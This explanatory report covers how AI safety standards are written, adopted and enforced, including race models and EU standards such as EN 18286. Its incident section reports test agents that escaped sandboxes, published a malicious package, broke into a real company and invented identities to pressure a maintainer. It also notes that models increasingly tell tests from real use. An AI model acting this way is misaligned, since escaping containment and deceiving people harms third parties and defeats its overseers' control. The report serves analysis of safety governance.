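# Safety Standards for AI Development: How They Are Set, Spread and Enforced

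## What is a safety standard, and what makes it binding?

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of requirements for building, testing, releasing or running AI systems, meant to prevent harm. The requirements may cover the system itself, such as how reliably it must refuse to help with a cyberattack, or the organisation behind it, such as who must approve a release. Engineers have worked to shared standards since the nineteenth century, and in 1901 Britain set up the first national body to write them. Standards specific to AI are only a few years old, and most are not binding until a company, a customer, a court or a legislature makes them so.

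The rules discussed here apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Formal standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, records practices that its member companies share. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models, as do private evaluators such as the non-profit METR and the security company Irregular.

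### How a text gains force

Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), part of the IEC's online vocabulary, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A technical standard is therefore a written, agreed specification of how to make, test or manage something, though people also use the word "standard" more loosely.

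A best practice is a way of working that informed people regard as the best now available. No official body has to approve it, and nobody has to have written it down. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices for safety evaluations drew on interviews and workshops with experts at member companies, in a field with little scientific consensus.

A norm is what people in a trade usually do and expect of each other, and it can fall well short of best practice. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), for example, describes a test that went wrong in July 2026. The institute had tested models with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off, a set-up it called "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". It has since changed its own procedures.

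A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own. Frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will identify, test for and reduce severe risks, began as voluntary commitments. A law binds everyone within its scope, and courts or regulators can punish a breach.

The same sentence can appear in a standard, a technical specification, a code of practice or a regulation. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards body HZN, classes all four as "normative documents". In practice, they differ in who backs the text and what happens to someone who ignores it. A text can also move from one category to another.

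A contract is often the quickest way to make a safety standard binding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out best practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and asked all of them to commit. When Anthropic later assessed the incidents behind this change, it described the practices as requirements that partners must meet before they run such models. No legislature had acted in between, but the developer controls access to the models, so a tester who wants the work has to accept its terms.

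Procurement works similarly on a larger scale when a big buyer makes a standard a condition of sale. For example, British government departments require Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic security controls, for some contracts. AISI urges organisations of all kinds to demand it throughout their supply chains.

Courts can give force to a practice that no contract mentions. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant took less than reasonable care, and published standards and common practice in the trade are both evidence of what counts as reasonable care. Following common practice is not a complete defence, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though few tug lines supplied them. By the same reasoning, a court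 could treat a published rule on containing AI models as evidence against a tester who ignored it, even if the tester's competitors ignored it too.

Finally, a legislature can cite a standard or build it into a legal scheme. In the European Union, European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The standard stays voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance by other means. Promises to follow a standard can also carry some legal weight, because a company that falsely advertises compliance may break laws against misleading advertising, which most countries have.

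### Three kinds of rule

Rules also differ in what they ask for, and this largely decides how easily anyone can check them.

A prescriptive rule names an action to take. Anthropic's practices for outside testers include several, such as keeping the keys that give access to the model outside the test environment. An inspector can see whether a tester has followed a rule like this, and two inspectors will usually agree. But a tester can follow the rule exactly and still have an unsafe set-up, because whoever wrote the rule had particular dangers in mind and the next danger may be different. Prescriptive rules also go out of date quickly because AI models change every few months.

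A performance rule names a result and leaves the method open. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cites one such rule from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: model evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must be sound in itself, its results must carry over to real conditions, and someone else must be able to repeat it. Such a rule directly addresses what people care about, and it still applies when the technology changes. But somebody has to find a way to measure the result, and a pass only shows that the result held under the test conditions.

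A management-system rule requires an organisation to run a process. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is of this type, and so is one recommendation in the voluntary guidance that three US government bodies issued in October 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want company executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after staff have informed them of the risks. An auditor can read the minutes and interview the people who attended. It is much harder to establish whether the executives decided well, and a company with excellent records can still run a dangerous test.

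Most documents mix the three. After its incident, AISI committed to building finer network controls into its cyber tests, which is a prescriptive measure, and to requiring staff to justify internet access, which is a rule about process.

### Who does the checking

Standards professionals use the term conformity assessment for checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The main arrangements differ in how independent the checker is of those being checked.

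The cheapest way to show compliance is self-declaration, in which an organisation announces that it complies. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, has published an account of how it fulfils AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A public declaration like this gives outsiders specific claims to examine, but SecureBio, a member of the forum, helped write the standard, applied it and judged its own compliance.

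A customer may instead check its supplier. Customers have a reason to check carefully, since a supplier's mistake can cause problems for them, and the contract can give them access that outsiders lack. But they may not be concerned about harm to people outside the contract.

In independent certification, a body that had no part in the work checks whether an organisation or product meets the standard and, if so, confirms this in writing. The applicant usually pays the certifier, so a lenient certifier may win more business. The usual remedy is accreditation, in which another body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks that certifiers are competent and impartial.

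Outside evaluators of frontier models typically write an assessment or an opinion instead of issuing a certificate. This tells readers more about what the evaluators found, but leaves open who vouches for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes such work as a way to confirm a developer's claims and to add independence and expertise "where appropriate". Critics cited by Johnson object that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, including METR, when they could hire established cybersecurity firms. In other industries, accreditation is meant to settle such doubts by testing evaluators' competence in advance.

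### One rule in four steps

A safety rule protects people only after four steps: someone writes it, an organisation adopts it, an engineer applies it, and someone checks that it is being followed. One example is the rule that a model under dangerous-capability testing must have no route to the open internet. Developers and their partners run such tests to learn, for example, whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. They often switch off the model's usual safeguards to see the full extent of its abilities, so the test environment itself has to contain the model. In 2026 this rule failed, or was missing, at several organisations, and their published accounts make it possible to trace the rule through these steps.

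*Writing.* Under Anthropic's version, from August 2026, cyber evaluations should by default run in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the interface through which the tester reaches the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator are to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope.

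A safety standard can fail at this stage because the rule in force permits the risk. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, because human attackers have it and a test without it may understate what a model can do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents (models acting on their own over many steps) took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. The institute conceded that it had once judged the risk acceptable and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, but also calls for an urgent discussion of standards for it. Neither Anthropic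 nor AISI adopted a flat ban on internet access.

Writers can also leave out the hard case. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published its guidance on automated evaluations in July 2026. The guidance excludes tests of agents and refers readers elsewhere for matters such as sandbox configuration. This was a defensible way to keep a first document manageable, but the text the governments agreed on did not settle the question raised by that summer's incidents.

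*Adoption.* A company adopts the rule by making it part of its policy and contracts. Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations under the new practices, which it also applies internally. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and introducing live monitoring.

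Many organisations may never adopt the standard. The US guidance is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) is also guidance. It advises testers to contain agents and not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Organisations that do adopt a standard may still not apply it where the danger is. In spring 2026 Anthropic carried out a company-wide security effort, which included blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. By its own account, its work on containing and monitoring agents missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

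To apply a standard, an engineer has to turn a sentence into settings that block all outgoing traffic except the one permitted connection, then try to reach an outside address and confirm that the attempt fails. Engineers often do this under time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of evaluations, which can involve thousands of simulations with varying settings.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when a safeguard is stated in a prompt but not verified. The company's prompts told its Claude models that they had no internet access, and everyone involved intended the machines to be offline. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were online, and neither side knew because nobody had verified the setting. One model published a malicious package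 on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Another broke into a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target.

Applying a rule carefully may still not be enough. OpenAI (2026) reported that its test environment had no direct internet access, only an internal server for installing software packages, and that its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that server. Whoever writes the rule needs to decide whether such a server counts as a route to the internet, because the engineer cannot be expected to guess.

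An outside checker can inspect the settings or study records of what the models did, and inspecting the settings is much more likely to reveal a problem. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of exchanges. At that rate, a checker who reads 100 random transcripts has less than a 1 percent chance of finding one. Testing the internet connection itself looks for the cause, which is present whether or not a model exploits it. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations began would have helped to find the problem sooner.

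Even a very large search of the records can miss incidents. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that also came from machines with internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR that had not yet begun. The overlooked transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

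A checker also depends on what the organisation under review will show and allow. When METR staff reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report, they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR got much better terms for the investigation of the testing incidents: an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic agreed to both arrangements voluntarily.

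## Why is knowing how to build a safe system not enough?

Before the 2026 testing incidents, engineers at Anthropic and Irregular knew how to check whether a machine could reach the internet, but through an oversight nobody ran the check. Some argue that developers will also leave out safety measures on purpose, because taking them puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

Safety measures take time or money, or reduce performance. Much of the harm from leaving them out falls on people other than the developer, and customers don't pay extra for care because they cannot easily tell which developer took it. A careful developer may therefore fall behind a careless rival. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, call this a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off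 if all of them took care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners.

### What safety costs

AI researchers call what developers give up to make a system safe the alignment tax, or safety tax. Many use the term only for lost ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the general performance that a model "will inevitably sacrifice" when developers fine-tune it (train it further) on safety data. The survey cites Lin and colleagues, who found that training models from human feedback (people's ratings of their answers) made them worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that greater safety came with larger losses of ability.

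The tax is not inevitable, though. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, so the tax is zero if the model reasons as well as it did before. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of evidence and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's early training data and only marginally affects its general abilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low tax, and it counts difficulty of implementation as part of that tax.

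Developers also pay for data, testing and research into social effects. They may have to delay a release or turn down a lucrative product. Askell and colleagues point out that delay is especially costly if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage. Companies publish much less about these costs than about benchmark scores. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had put safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place "at reasonable costs", but gave no figure and warned that the costs might not stay reasonable for more capable models.

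### Who bears the harm, and who can see it

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. A faulty AI model in a critical system could likewise harm many people who never chose to use it. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has reason to give too little weight to the worst disasters.

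Customers could correct part of this by refusing to buy unsafe systems, but they would need to know which systems those are. An airline passenger can't inspect the aircraft's software, and a neural network's inner workings are even harder to judge. Waiting to see which products fail exposes people to harm. Even developers have difficulty telling whether their systems are safe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A developer that has taken great care may therefore struggle to prove it.

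### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

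A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

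Adding teams therefore reduces safety, because each team has a smaller chance of winning anyway and so has less to lose by taking risks. Setting μ = 2 makes differences in capability count for up to twice as much as differences in safety. With that setting and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
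| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster in the model rises when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up gains nothing by trying to overtake it. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

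Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger because the winner is likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

Each team in the model also chooses only once, so it cannot respond to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets too far ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, and when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Secrecy makes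 restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. So whether openness helps depends on whether rivals can use what they learn to respond to each other, or only to decide when to take risks.

### Two developers and a shared rule

An example with two developers, A and B, and illustrative numbers shows what a rule can change. Customers are worth 12 in total, and the developers get 6 each if they make the same choice about whether to do safety work. If only one skips it, that developer releases sooner and takes 9, leaving 3 for the other. Doing the safety work costs a developer 1. Each developer that skips it causes harm that costs A and B 1 each, for example through lost public trust, and costs outsiders 6.

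| | B takes care | B skips safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A 5, B 5, outsiders 0 | A 1, B 8, outsiders −6 |
| **A skips safety work** | A 8, B 1, outsiders −6 | A 4, B 4, outsiders −12 |

A gains 3 by skipping safety work, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it and get 4 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had done it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term in reporting on a petition whose signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down alone.

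If the two developers only promise to take care, the payoffs stay the same and each still gains 3 by breaking its promise. Suppose instead that a rule fines either developer 8 for skipping safety work, and an inspector catches half of all violations. Skipping the work then costs an average of 4 in fines.

| With the checked rule | B takes care | B skips safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A 5, B 5 | A 1, B 4 |
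| **A skips safety work** | A 4, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

Each developer now does better by 1 if it takes care, whatever the other does. If the inspector caught only a quarter of violations, the average fine would be 2, less than the 3 gained by skipping, and both developers would skip again. The rule works only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain from skipping.

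Anthropic's public statements fit this pattern. Lawfare quotes an essay from the Anthropic Institute in which the company says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped a pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy states that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic loosened its promise in anticipation of the problem. A company that wants to keep going also has an obvious interest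 in saying that its rivals leave it no choice.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model with three labs to estimate what a common rule might achieve. If the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partially, and much of the benefit is lost.

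What the rule requires also matters. In Gan's model, requiring all labs to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, but leaving them free to race, reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent. None of these figures is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the labs' sensitivity to competition so that they would race at the assumed speed.

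### Agreement is not adoption

If incentives are the problem, agreement on good practice will not solve it. An expert survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, supports this. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. They invited 92 experts from such companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

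On average, 85.2 percent of respondents supported a given practice and 4.6 percent opposed it. Support reached 98 percent for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The least popular practice, notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model, still had a slightly positive average score of 0.4. Respondents from the companies gave higher average scores (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16).

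Respondents supported three ordinary features of corporate risk management, giving average scores of 1.3 or 1.4 to a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. But Schuett and colleagues concluded from public information that the labs did not seem to have any of them. They also thought it unlikely that labs were following all 50 practices well enough.

The survey has clear limits. The authors chose whom to invite, and they suspected that the abstract wording of the practices raised agreement. Respondents could support "red teaming" without saying how much of it should happen or who may stop a release because of the results, and they did not have to say what they would give up for any of the practices. Company staff may also have been less supportive of practices that could delay their work. They gave 1.4 to pausing development when tests reveal dangerous capabilities,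 against 1.9 among other respondents, and 0.5 to notifying a government before release, against 1.5 among academics. With so few respondents, neither difference was statistically significant.

The survey is now dated, and labs have since adopted some of the practices on its list. But public promises have not ensured that companies follow through. Researchers who later scored companies on their 2023 White House commitments found that many fell well short.

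### Do markets reward safety?

One objection to this argument is that customers may prefer safe products. In the example above, taking care costs a developer 1 and spares it 1 in harm from its own product, so its choice depends on whether skipping safety work wins or loses customers. If customers could see who had skipped it and went elsewhere, both developers would take care without any inspector. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this possibility in a race model, where the public may find out that a developer ignored precautions, and that developer then earns nothing. The model assumes a probability for this, so it doesn't show how often it would really happen.

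Some safety work also improves the product. Training on human ratings made models somewhat worse at translation but better at following instructions, which customers want. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Fixing this makes the chatbot both safer and better. In Tsoy's economic model, competing businesses that build on the same AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The company that supplies the AI model may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

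This answers the argument, but only for some kinds of harm. Tsoy considers frequent, smaller errors, which customers notice and care about, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Markets give companies much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm people who aren't their customers.

Insurers could in principle fill part of that gap by charging careless developers more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, one expert proposes that developers form a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, which would set minimum standards and let members police each other.

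Askell and colleagues also raise several doubts about their own argument, since developers may behave differently from the players in these models. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and sometimes do better. An AI race may have no finishing line, in which case developers meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other's conduct. The people who run and staff companies often care about more than profit. On the other hand, a company may neglect safety without deciding to, because it fails to foresee the consequences. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

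*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also tended to make them choose it more often.

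This fits the idea of a race to the bottom but only weakly supports it. The researchers found these patterns only in exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. The game also favoured unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains that unsafe development earned more in every round, whatever the opponent did. The setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test what people do when others bear the harm.

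Researchers have measured how much ability models lose from particular safety methods and documented how hard it is to test models reliably. The harm to outsiders follows from ordinary economic reasoning, though its size in the worst cases is a matter of judgement. In the race models, researchers assume, rather than measure, how much business a careful AI developer loses to a careless one and how much being first is worth. If those amounts are small, competition is a weak reason to skip safety work.

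### When there is no method to adopt

All of this assumes that developers who want to take care know how. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any team can be completely safe if it gives up enough speed, and in the two-developer example, taking care removes all harm. That may not be true for the most capable AI systems, and norms and penalties can't make developers use a safety method that nobody has invented.

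Anthropic described two such gaps in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. The company also cited a report on protecting models from theft, in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If a law required such security now, a developer would be unable to provide it and would have to stop work or break the law.

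A rule that slows development can still help by giving researchers time to find better safety methods. Slowing down helps for this reason in the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, but both models assume that safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime. In Gan's model, if that knowledge stopped growing, a longer delay would only prolong people's exposure to the dangers of AI systems already in use.

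## Who writes formal standards for AI, and how?

Someone has to write a common rule like the one in the two-developer example, and word it precisely enough for an inspector to apply. In most industries, committees of experts at standards bodies write these rules. The experts are usually volunteers whose employers pay for their time. They aim for consensus, which in this field means that no important group still has a serious objection, even if some members would prefer a different text.

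### The main bodies

ISO and IEC run a joint committee for AI standards, JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), Germany's DIN and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). About 40 of them can vote, and about 25 more observe. Each voting member has one vote, so Malta's counts for as much as China's. Companies have no vote. A Google engineer or a university researcher takes part through a national body, whose own committee works out the country's position.

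CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Their members are national bodies from 34 countries, and formal votes give large countries more weight than small ones. JTC 21 can adopt a text from SC 42 instead of writing its own, as it did with ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology. It also writes harmonised standards for EU law, and these can gain a legal effect that SC 42's standards lack.

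The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes its own guidance and invites public comments, but no outside members vote on it. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models and works with developers on voluntary standards. ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, holds the American vote at SC 42, though NIST's experts help form the American position.

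The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. Individual engineers can vote on many of its standards without going through a national body. A draft passes if at least 75 percent of the ballot group vote and at least 75 percent of those voting for or against approve it.

| Body | Who approves a text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National bodies, one vote each | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems |
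| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries | EN 18286, on quality management under the EU's AI Act |
| NIST | NIST itself, after public comment | AI Risk Management Framework |
| IEEE | A ballot group of engineers or organisations | IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems |

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it does not require any AI system to pass a particular test. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can adopt it, and independent bodies certify those that do.

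Senior managers must set a policy on AI and give named people responsibility for carrying it out. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them, and separately assess how the systems could affect individuals and society. It must also keep records, audit itself at planned intervals, have senior managers review the results, and correct faults.

An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as the quality of training data, the reporting of concerns and the information that users receive. The organisation compares its plans with this list and writes a document stating which controls it applies and why it has left out the others.

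The organisation therefore chooses which of its activities the system covers, how much risk is acceptable, which controls it needs and how to test its models. In 2026, for example, AISI came to regret its decision to let models reach the open internet during cyber tests. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a tester would have to assess that risk, record the decision and review it at planned intervals, but could still allow the connection. The duty to review might have led AISI to reconsider sooner, but organisations set their own review intervals.

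### EN 18286, from request to legal effect

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Article 17 requires each provider to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI and for dealing with the authorities. EN 18286 sets out in detail how to meet that requirement.

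The Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The original deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Adam Leon Smith, who helps to lead SC 42's work on testing AI, reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001, an obvious standard to reuse, did not fully match the AI Act. The Commission later explained that the two texts differ fundamentally in their aims and their definitions of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation usually judges against its own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where the harm is to people's health, safety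 and fundamental rights.

ISO/IEC 42001 also falls short of Article 17 in practical ways. BSI (2026) compared the two and found nothing in the international standard to match three of the article's duties: having a strategy for complying with the Act, reporting serious incidents, and communicating with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does offer controls for data management, but an organisation can choose to leave them out.

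One of JTC 21's working groups wrote the text, led by a convenor from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small firms. By early 2026, seven Commission officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers. They could explain the law and comment on drafts, but they had no vote and did not write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope, their level of technical detail and how they fitted together.

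The committee missed the April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the organisations' technical boards adopted an "exceptional package of measures" in October 2025 to speed up the work. One measure allowed a draft to skip the usual second vote and go straight to publication if national bodies approved it at the comment stage.

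**Comment and vote.** Once a European draft is ready, it goes to a public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote. The drafters deal with the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again on the final text before CEN and CENELEC ratify it. According to Longterm Wiki, the enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025. National comment periods can differ, and DIN (2026) took comments in Germany from 20 February to 20 April 2026.

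**Publication and citation.** EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. It had no special legal status until the Commission had checked it against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026.

A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to conform with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. If a company that sells software for sorting job applications follows it, a regulator who doubts the company's quality management has to explain why the presumption should not hold. A competitor that designed its own quality management system may also comply with the law, but it has to show this point by point.

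The presumption covers only the company's procedures. Other articles of the Act cover whether the software sorts applications accurately or discriminates against some applicants, and in October 2026 JTC 21 was still working on the standards for those articles. EN 18286 is one part of an unfinished set, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" seems too strong.

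### How late standards delayed the law

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. By mid-2026 providers still had no harmonised standard to follow. On 8 July, EU legislators passed an amending law that moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 four days later.

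The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards as one reason for the regulation. Without standards, each provider would have had to work out for itself what the AI Act required, at a higher cost than legislators had expected. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities to supervise the rules.

The delay will have effects after 2027. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from rules that would apply to an identical tool launched a month later. Many AI products change so often that their providers may soon lose this exemption.

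Tying the law's timetable to the standards also creates an awkward incentive, because companies with staff on the committee gain time when its work is late. This doesn't show that anyone stalled. The drafters had a hard task because they started before the Act was final and had only nine months between its official publication in July 2024 and their first deadline.

### General-purpose models are not covered

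The high-risk standards apply to AI systems with particular uses, not to general-purpose models themselves, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If OpenAI sold a tool for screening job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply to that tool. But EN 18286 would not give OpenAI a method for finding out whether the underlying model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

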